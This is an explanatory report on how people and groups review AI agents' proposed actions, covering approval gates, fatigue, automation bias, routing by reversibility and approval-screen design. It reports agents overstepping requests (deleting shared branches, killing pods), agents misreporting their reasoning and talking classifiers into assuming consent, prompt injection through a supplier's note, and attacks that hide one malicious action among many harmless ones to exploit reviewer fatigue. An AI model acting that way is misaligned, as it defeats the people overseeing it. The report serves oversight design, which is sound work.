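# How groups of people review actions proposed by AI systems, and how time pressure and fatigue undermine the review

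## What reviewing an AI system's proposed action involves

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal by taking actions as well as writing text. Someone gives it a task, such as finding out why a website is slow. The model plans the work and carries it out by calling tools, which are programs that let it read files, run commands, send messages, change a database or spend money. It reads what each tool returns and picks the next step. Most steps are harmless, but a few can destroy data, expose secrets or move money, and many systems stop the agent and ask a person before it takes one of these. A *proposed action* is a specific step that an AI system asks to take and has not yet taken. An *approval request* is the message that presents a proposed action to one or more people to approve or reject.

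Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why checking an agent's work afterwards is not enough. Agents make mistakes with serious or irreversible consequences, and people who inspect only the finished output do not reliably catch them. Testing before release is not enough either, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) also treats the time before a decision takes effect as critical for human intervention, but warns that adding a human does not in itself improve outcomes.

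### The approval gate

Engineers call the stopping point an approval gate. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes one for a customer-support agent that can cancel orders. The developer marks the cancellation tool as needing approval. When the model calls the tool to cancel order 123, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool, and returns the pending call and a saved state of the run. A person approves or rejects the call, and the same run continues from the saved state. If the review takes time, the developer can store the state and resume the run later.

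*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for company software in which the system saves the tool's name, its exact parameters and a risk assessment, so that the action that runs after approval matches the one in the request. The system sends the request to one or more designated approvers, and if they refuse it, the agent receives their reasons. But circumstances can change while a request waits, so a deletion that was safe when the agent asked may be unsafe an hour later, even with the same parameters.

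Some approval gates let the reviewer modify a proposed action as well as approve or reject it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which a high-risk action waits until the user does one of the three.

For example, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, may edit a program and then propose running its tests. A box headed "Bash command" shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and a question about whether to proceed. The user can say yes, say yes and stop further questions about commands of that kind, say yes and hand later reviews to software, or say no. The user can also attach a comment. If the answer is no, the agent receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues working. If the answer is yes, the agent receives the comment only after the command has run, so a reviewer who wants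 the action changed has to refuse it and explain. Most users no longer start with these prompts. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, new terminal sessions start by default in a mode where a second AI model reviews actions, though users can still choose the manual mode. The page advises against relying on the automatic mode in place of review for sensitive operations.

Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a specification for purchases by shopping agents, a buyer can approve one specific, finalised checkout. In AP2's *Flow Examples*, the agent assembles a cart and the merchant signs the checkout. A trusted screen then shows the buyer what the approval would authorise. To approve it, the buyer authenticates, for instance with a biometric check, and consents. Before taking payment, the merchant checks that the cart still matches the approved checkout, in case it has changed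 since the buyer looked. In another version, the buyer approves a set of limits beforehand and leaves, and the merchant can ask the buyer to return if the purchase does not clearly fit them.

### Harmful requests that looked reasonable

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else.

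Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger case. During a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of processors. The software reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

Anthropic chose these cases to explain a product, and they don't show how often such things happen, but they do show the problems a reviewer faces. Anthropic distinguishes four causes of dangerous actions: an overeager agent that goes beyond what the user would approve, an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, hostile instructions planted in something the agent reads, and a model with a goal of its own. It had clear examples of overeagerness and honest mistakes from its own testing, but when it wrote, it had not seen a model with its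 own goal in practice. An overeager action is hard to spot because it looks like sensible problem-solving, and the reviewer has to notice that it goes further than anyone asked.

### Misses and wrongful refusals

A review can fail by approving a harmful action, called a *miss*, or by blocking a harmless one, called a *wrongful refusal*. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful actions that the review blocks, so a review with a catch rate of 80% misses one harmful action in five.

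Reducing how often a reviewer blocks harmless actions tends to increase how often it allows dangerous ones, and vice versa. Anthropic measured this in its two-stage automated reviewer. The first stage, tuned for caution, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and allowed 6.6% of dangerous ones. After a second, more careful stage re-examined the flagged actions, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but allowed 17% of dangerous ones. The figures for dangerous actions are rough because the test included only 52 real ones.

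Which error to fear more depends on what each costs. Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that an action is harmful, *M* the cost of a miss and *R* the cost of a wrongful refusal. Approving has an expected cost of *pM*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *R* / (*M* + *R*).

If approving a harmful action is as bad as refusing a harmless one, the reviewer should refuse only when harm is more likely than not. If it is 99 times as bad, a chance of harm above 1% is enough to justify refusing.

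This is why irreversible actions need a different standard. When people can reverse an action, *M* is the work of putting things right plus the damage in the meantime. When they cannot, *M* includes everything permanently lost. A wrongful refusal usually leaves the choice open, because the agent can ask again or find another way; in Claude Code, by Anthropic's account, it typically leads to one retry. But if a hospital system is down, waiting ten more minutes may do harm that no later approval can repair, and the formula then gives less reason to refuse.

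### Why a person at the gate may not catch the danger

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to overlook what it did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes people who rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It cites evidence from aviation and monitoring tasks, in which users acted on wrong advice from automated systems and overlooked problems the systems had failed to flag. This evidence comes from older systems that did not use AI.

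A reviewer can err by believing a false claim in an approval request or by missing something the request leaves out. For example, the agent may wrongly state that a file is a duplicate, and the reviewer may believe it. Or the request may not mention that no backup exists, and the reviewer may not think to ask.

Bengio and colleagues also report a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants annotated material with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. This evidence is also indirect, because annotating material differs from approving actions. But the finding about effort fits approval prompts well, since approving takes one keypress, while checking may mean opening logs, reading code or waking a colleague.

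*Habituation* is a gradual loss of attention to a recurring prompt that is nearly always harmless. Mitchell and colleagues, like Anthropic, use the term "approval fatigue" for users who repeatedly approve prompts and stop paying close attention. The term can mislead, because a well-rested person can become habituated in an afternoon. Habituation needs repetition, whereas automation bias can affect even the first request if the reviewer trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and most of the 1,053 paid testers in its experiment let a dangerous command through.

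### One approver, several approvers, or a group

In the coding and payment examples, one person decides. This is fast, and it is clear who approved the action. But the decision can draw only on what that person knows, and one lapse of attention can cause them to miss a problem.

An organisation can ask several people to review an AI system's proposed action separately, then apply a rule to their answers, such as requiring two approvals out of three. The reviewers do not need to meet or work at the same time, but one may know something relevant that the others never learn.

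An approval request can also go to a *review group*, the people who must decide on it together. They see the same request, share what they know and make one decision. Through discussion, a fact that only one member knows can change everyone's mind, but a confident mistake can spread the same way.

Organisations that involve more than one person in a review hope to gain knowledge, since few people understand both a database and the security rules around it. Extra reviewers add knowledge only if they know different things and say so. Organisations also hope that a second reader will notice what the first overlooked, but this fails if both make the same error, as may well happen when they read the same misleading summary. Finally, they hope to share responsibility, so that no employee is solely responsible for a dangerous decision. Approvers who share responsibility may take more care, but each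 may also assume that somebody else has checked.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, found that the freedom they gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. This variation is another reason to treat approval as a matter for teams. The study recommends that teams agree on which actions can go ahead without approval, which need it and who checks the effects.

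### An invented example: the 02:40 request

The following case is invented. A company's service has been failing for some time, and an AI operations agent is helping to repair it. At 02:40 the agent sends a single request for approval to (a) switch customers to a standby database, a second copy the company keeps ready for emergencies, and (b) delete the damaged original. It says disk space will run out in 30 minutes, so the deadline is 03:10.

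Three people must decide. The database engineer, who knows the system best, has been awake for 19 hours. The security engineer is just starting a shift. The incident lead, who coordinates the response, works in another time zone, where it is daytime.

The agent has put two different actions into one message. The company can probably reverse the switch, with some work to bring back any records that customers create on the standby in the meantime, but nobody can reverse the deletion. If the standby lacks the last hour of orders, the damaged original may hold the only copy, along with evidence of what went wrong. Deleting it would also make (a) irreversible, because there would be nothing left to switch back to. The reviewer could make a lasting miss by approving a harmful deletion, or a wrongful refusal that keeps customers locked out by rejecting a safe switch. The deadline makes it tempting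 to approve both actions quickly with a single yes, but so far only the agent has claimed that there is a deadline.

The review of such a request involves these steps:

1. Someone, or a rule written beforehand, decides whether the request needs a group. Sending an action to human reviewers instead of letting software decide is *escalation*.
2. The reviewers receive the information on which they will judge.
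3. A voting rule settles how many of them must agree.
4. The reviewers judge the request, first separately and then in discussion.
5. They pause before approving, if the action warrants it.
6. If a deadline presses, they decide what they can safely do before it expires.
7. They establish whether anyone is too tired, or otherwise unfit, to take part.
8. One named person, the *decision owner*, records the group's decision and answers for it.
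9. The organisation tests whether its reviews catch harmful requests.

The order is not strict. The check for tiredness, for instance, has to come before anyone's vote counts.

### How little research covers groups

Direct experiments on human review of agents mostly study people working alone. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions to approve or deny an agent's action, with one of four displays of the evidence. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants whom the system asked at each step approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected what the agent had produced, but never obtained the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about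 the same from task to task while their success at finding defects varied widely, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review has worked.

No known published experiment has a group decide together on an agent's proposed action. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds "significant empirical gaps" even in the wider field of human oversight of AI, where most work is conceptual or uses controlled and rather artificial checking tasks. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) notes earlier calls to study teams as well as one person supervising one system. The closest work on groups concerns AI advice. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) cites a comparison of groups and individuals using AI to assess the risk that offenders would reoffend. People given a risk score must still make a decision and carry it out, whereas an agent acts as soon as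 people approve its request.

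## Choosing which actions go to a group

An approval request sent to a group takes up the attention of every member. In the experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, volunteers working alone took a median of 33 seconds per decision when the screen summarised what the action would lead to. At that pace, 100 requests a day would take one reviewer 55 minutes and a group of three a combined 2 hours 45 minutes, not counting discussion. There is also some evidence that people check requests less carefully after they have answered many. Sending every request to a group may therefore worsen the review of the few that matter.

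### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and gave them a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

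The testers caught the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, the AI model that reviews actions in Claude Code's automatic mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and the testers blocked six that it would have allowed. By subtraction, 110 commands got past both.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The early figure is at least as worrying as the fall. About 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it, before a long run of harmless prompts could have dulled their attention, so cutting the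 number of prompts would not have helped most of them.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making automatic mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than an engineer protecting a real database, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Every tester decided alone, so 13.6% is not an estimate of what a review group would catch.

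In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. These figures don't measure how often users catch harmful actions, since most single prompts probably concern safe commands, and users may reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different design. Still, users clearly treat plans and permission prompts differently. Plans also arrive less often and give users more to judge.

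Many users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had let actions run without prompts in 80 of those reports, and the prompt did not make the effect clear in 31, with some reports involving both problems. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

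### When AI produces more than people can review

Code review offers a longer record of what happens when requests increase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Reviewing code is different from approving an agent's action, but much of the code in this study came from AI tools. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues normally review before it is merged.

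The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company relied increasingly on automated review to keep up:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
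| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if people have a fixed amount of careful attention and handle extra reviews by approving them without comment.

The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards. Automated review may have made up for the lost human attention, or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that has become harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools.

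Open-source projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged code changes (pull requests) per quarter in AI research projects on GitHub. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. For developers who run fleets of agents, the share of changes that another person reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

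### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to show how asking a person more often can let more danger through. A piece of software called the guard scores each proposed action for risk. It approves actions that score below a threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, *r*, is the chance of catching a harmful action, and it depends on the load, which is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far:

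*r*(load) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

Capacity is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before attention slips. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every harmful action up to the 25th request. Reliability then falls by 0.02 for each request over capacity, so at a load of 50 it is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. It reaches 0.2 at a load of 65 and stays there at higher loads.

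Turan applied this to 125 actions of a coding agent, labelled by hand and weighted towards hard cases. The escalation rate is the share of actions that the guard sends to the reviewer. Turan varied the threshold to find the rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
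|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, escalating everything does worse than escalating about two-thirds or three-quarters of the requests. With a capacity of 25 and full escalation, about half of the 125 requests reach the reviewer after reliability has fallen to 0.2.

Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve without fitting it to data from real reviewers, so the finding that full escalation is worse follows partly from the assumption that reliability falls with load. The percentages are also unsuitable as targets, because 83 of the 125 actions were labeled dangerous, a far larger share than a real reviewer is likely to see, and the formula leaves out recovery through rest. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer never misses anything, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

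The model is still useful for working out what an extra request costs. Suppose reliability is in its falling stretch and the reviewer will see *D* more harmful actions before it reaches the floor. One extra request lowers the chance of catching each of them by 0.02, which adds 0.02 × *D* expected misses. If the extra action has a chance *p* of being harmful, and the guard would otherwise approve it, sending it to the reviewer prevents *p* × *r* expected misses. If all misses are equally costly, the request is worth sending only when

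*p* × *r* > 0.02 × *D*.

If the reviewer's reliability is 0.5 and two harmful actions are still to come, the extra action should go to the reviewer only if its chance of being harmful is above 8%. The real numbers will differ, but an organisation that ignores how each request affects later reviews fails to count the harmful actions the reviewer may miss as a result.

An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a capacity of 25. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When the guard escalated 26%, the reviewer caught the malicious action every time until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless ones. Careful sorting therefore delays such an attack but doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to send enough harmless actions first.

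### Sorting by consequence

Claude Code's automatic mode already sorts actions before review, according to Anthropic. The agent can read and search files without review because those tools cannot change anything. It can also edit files inside the project without review because version control keeps the earlier versions. Most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project, go to a classifier for review. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants one of those actions has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

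An organisation with a review group also needs to decide which actions one person can approve and which need several people. The procedure below extends existing practice to cover this decision, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. *Prohibition.* Does a written rule forbid the action whatever the reason for it? If so, software refuses it and no reviewer spends time on it.
2. *Reversibility.* Can someone restore the earlier state, how long would that take, and what harm would happen meanwhile? A backup counts only if somebody has checked that it exists and works.
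3. *Reach.* Who or what does the action affect beyond the agent's own workspace? Deleting a scratch file affects one task, while changing a shared password can lock out a whole company.
4. *Uncertainty.* Is it clear what the action will do, and that someone with authority asked for it?

The answers lead to one of four routes:

| Route | Which actions take it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic refusal | Those that a written rule forbids | Publishing customer records |
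| Automatic approval | Reversible, limited to the agent's workspace, and clear in effect | Editing a file under version control |
| Review group | Irreversible, and either wide in reach or uncertain; also any serious action that no one person knows enough to judge | Deleting a production database |
| One reviewer | Everything else | Restarting a shared service |

The agent should not decide which actions go to the group, because it may have misunderstood the fact that makes an action dangerous. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong explanation cannot influence it. It makes sense to withhold the agent's explanations from whatever selects actions for group review, too.

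Uncertainty is the hardest of these to judge. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the monitoring software can return "unknown" as well as "allowed" or "violation", so that an action is not treated as safe just because evidence is missing. An organisation could send every "unknown" to a person. Disagreement between reviewers is another warning sign. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. These reviewers were simulated, but human reviewers may well differ in the same way, so they should agree on the rules beforehand.

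AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions also run automatically, but the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions need explicit approval before they run. Software blocks actions that break a policy before a person sees them, which resembles automatic refusal. The middle tier has no equivalent in the table above. It saves attention because nobody has to respond, but a notification protects people only if someone reads it in time to reverse the action.

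Other guidance uses similar criteria. The governance framework for AI agents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before an action with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. None of the three specifies when an action needs more than one approver.

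Sorting actions by rule saves attention only if the rules settle some of them without asking anyone. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, some of the 113 participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them later. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action separately (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, participants had approved 133 when the system asked. The participants had no software background and were supervising a simulated day of everyday tasks, and a team of engineers might write firmer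 rules. Even so, if the rules send most actions to a group, the group will still face the heavy review load that the rules were meant to reduce.

Organisations may also want to relax the rules as an agent builds up a good record, but that record is weak evidence about rare harm. After 300 similar actions without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1% (three divided by the number of trials gives a rough 95% upper limit). When the consequences of missing a harmful action are serious enough, even a 1% chance of harm can justify refusal. The record is even weaker evidence if some harm went unnoticed.

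Even a well-sorted queue can grow too long. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations set a maximum load for each reviewer, risk tier and period. It also recommends that they track how long requests wait, how quickly reviewers answer and how often reviewers catch errors planted as a test. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation would slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. This delays the agents instead of making reviewers read less to keep up.

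### Reviewing a plan or a batch

A group can review a whole plan once and skip most of the individual steps. This interrupts reviewers less often and can reveal danger that no single step shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look acceptable, and the request is harmful only because of what an earlier step put in the file.

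But reviewing the plan might not have caught this either. The original plan could have been to total the invoices and send a report, which is harmless, and the danger arose only later, when the agent read the note. An agent writes its plan before it has seen everything it will find, and the plan often leaves out the exact file, account or command. An approved plan can also look like permission for more than the reviewers meant to allow. Anthropic found this problem when it examined dangerous actions that its classifier had allowed. In most of them, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the user as having consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (the pull request) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

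Plan review therefore suits work whose steps are predictable and mostly reversible, as long as software checks each action against the plan and stops the agent when it deviates. Reviewers should still approve each irreversible step separately, with its exact details in front of them, when the agent is ready to take it.

A batch puts several actions into one request. Batching works well when the actions are of the same kind and have the same consequences, such as renaming 200 files in a project under version control. In a mixed batch, reviewers can miss a dangerous action among harmless ones, and they have to approve or reject all of them together. The sorter should split a mixed batch and route each action separately. If it cannot, it should send the whole batch down the route for its most serious action. After a split, the reviewers of each part need to know about the other parts, because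 two actions that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

### Software approval or better human review

The 1,053-tester study is evidence for letting software take over routine approvals. Its classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did and did not get worse as sessions went on. Many users have also already turned the prompts off, so for them the realistic alternative to the classifier is no review. Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

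In a blog post responding to Anthropic's announcement, software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hostile instructions. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which would also leave fewer actions to approve.

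One argument for redesigning human review is that people's performance varies widely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who approved every action separately blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, participants blocked 45% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 76% with a summary of the consequences. Anthropic's 13.6% is therefore not a fixed limit on human attention. But 7 of the 18 actions in the first experiment and half of those in the second were harmful, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. A reviewer who sees one harmful request in a thousand may do much worse, even with a better screen.

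Handing routine approvals to software could also leave people less able to judge the difficult ones. Reid and colleagues warn that overseers may lose needed skills and recommend reserving some decisions for humans to keep them in practice. They also say that an AI model evaluating another AI system may make the same errors. If so, extra automatic checks would add less protection than they appear to.

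The evidence supports using software to review frequent, reversible actions, almost all of which people approve. This also makes human review easier to redesign, because reviewers then see few enough requests to examine each one properly. For irreversible actions with wide reach, a classifier that misses even one dangerous action in ten is not good enough on its own. Anthropic similarly recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. That advice is sensible, but it rests on judgement, because the experiment did not test careful review.

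### Splitting the 02:40 request

In the invented example, a sorting rule would divide the agent's request in two. Switching customers to the standby database has wide reach but can be undone while the original exists, so one reviewer who understands the databases could approve it. Deleting the original cannot be undone, affects customers' data and relies on the unchecked assumption that the standby is complete, so it would go to all three reviewers. Separating the actions also lets customers' service return before the group decides on the deletion. Whoever reviews the switch should know that the agent's next proposed action is to delete the original.

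## What the reviewers are shown

Reviewers can judge an approval request only on what they are shown and what they can quickly find out. The experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives some idea of how much this matters. The researchers divided the 80 volunteers among four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
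|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts as the third screen, arranged around what the action would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging the facts may have helped too, but the evidence is weak. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Wrongful refusals also rose with fuller screens, from 8.3% to 14.2%. Only 20 volunteers used each screen.

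### The fields of an approval request

The fourth screen quoted the user's instruction word for word, showed the action as software had recorded it, stated the combined effect of the action and the steps before it, and linked each claim to a record the reviewer could open. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends that reviewers also see the data sources and possible consequences, with the main points highlighted so that they don't have to read raw logs.

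The eight fields below build on this advice, though nobody has tested them as a set. The right-hand column shows each field filled in for the deletion in the invented 02:40 example.

| Field | What it should state | Entry for the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | The command and its target, copied from the system that will run it | Delete the original customer database and all its files |
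| What it changes | The effect, including effects that depend on earlier steps | Frees disk space; destroys the original data; makes the switch to the standby permanent |
| Undoing it | Whether anyone can reverse it, how, and how long that takes | Only from a backup; no tested backup confirmed |
| Authority | Who set the goal, in their own words | Incident lead, 01:50: "Get customers back online." Nobody asked for a deletion |
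| Evidence | What someone or something has measured, and when | Newest order on the standby: 01:34. Newest order on the original: unknown |
| Alternatives | Other ways to reach the goal | Add disk space; move the original to another disk |
| Deadline | The time, who set it and on what basis | 03:10, according to the agent; no disk reading attached |
| If the answer is no | What happens next, and what happens if nobody answers | The original stays; effect of a full disk on the standby unknown; no answer counts as no |

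Software should fill in the exact action that reviewers see, because an agent's paraphrase can leave out an important detail. Reviewers also need more than the command, because *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that it may not reveal what will happen to the user's files.

The authority field separates the goal from the method. The incident lead wanted customers back online, and the agent chose deletion as one step toward that. Without the lead's original words, a reviewer could easily assume that somebody had already agreed to the deletion.

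If nobody has checked something, the field should read "unknown", because reviewers can easily skip an empty field or mistake an agent's guess for a measurement. In the example, the two unknowns about the newest order and the full disk are probably the most useful entries on the page, because they show reviewers what to find out.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the screen show users what will happen if they don't respond, and that the agent pause in that case. AWS likewise recommends a safe fallback, typically blocking the action.

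The request also has to show which responses are possible, because products differ. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists some that accept only yes or no and others that allow edits or comments. If a second reviewer edits a command after the first has approved it, the first approval no longer applies, and the software should send the edited command back to the first reviewer for approval.

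Even a well-designed request depends on software to detect the problem. In a separate test, the monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* detected 89.2% of 120 points at which an agent was about to break the user's rules. A reviewer would have seen no warning about the rest. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers using the fourth screen approved 7 of 30 harmful requests, as many as with the plain log. The screen's one sentence about the consequence may be too short to explain such a chain.

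### The agent's own account

The table has no field for the agent's reasons. Anthropic hides the agent's prose from its classifier because the agent could otherwise persuade the classifier to make a wrong decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved the action. Anthropic also removes what the agent's tools return, mainly to keep out hostile instructions. The classifier did worse on a test set of real overeager actions when Anthropic left both in. Because Anthropic restored both at once and the test set was small, the comparison does not show how much of the decline came from the agent's prose.

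Another version of the classifier saw only the agent's commands, without the user's messages. It let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. This supports keeping the authority field even if reviewers see none of the agent's reasoning.

People can probably be persuaded too. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. They also cite evidence that agents can misreport their own behaviour, by giving reasoning that does not reflect what drove an action or reports that conceal a failure. A reviewer who reads a confident account first may spend the rest of the review looking for reasons to agree with it.

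But people, unlike Anthropic's classifier, can check an agent's claims for themselves. If the agent writes that the original database is no longer needed because the standby is complete, a database engineer knows to check whether the standby is complete. Without the agent's explanation, the engineer might not know that the deletion depends on that assumption. Reviewers may also need to know where a detail came from. Anthropic accepts that its classifier cannot tell whether an agent found a job's identifier in a search or made it up, but a person reviewing an irreversible deletion should not have to accept that uncertainty. AWS goes further and treats a request without the agent's reasoning as a design mistake.

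For human reviewers, separating the agent's explanation from the facts seems better than hiding it. The explanation can go in its own box below the facts, under a heading such as "The agent's explanation (unchecked)", and nobody should use it to fill in a factual field. The software can also keep the box closed until each reviewer has formed a first view. This judgement draws on research on classifiers and on AI advice, and an experiment with people approving agents' actions could overturn it.

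### When explanations help

Most experiments on explanations study people who receive advice from an AI system and then decide for themselves, so their findings are indirect evidence about approval requests. In this field, *over-reliance* means agreeing with the AI when it is wrong.

In earlier experiments, people followed wrong advice from an AI about as often with an explanation as without one, even though an explanation could expose bad reasoning. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that this happens because people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they gain from it, and many simply accept the answer if checking is hard work. To test this, they asked participants to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, and varied the effort and benefits involved. Explanations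 did reduce over-reliance under some conditions.

An explanation helps reviewers only if it makes the answer easier to check. Following a route drawn on a maze is easier than finding one, so the drawing helps a reviewer catch mistakes. A paragraph about why the route is probably right gives the reviewer more to read without making the route easier to check.

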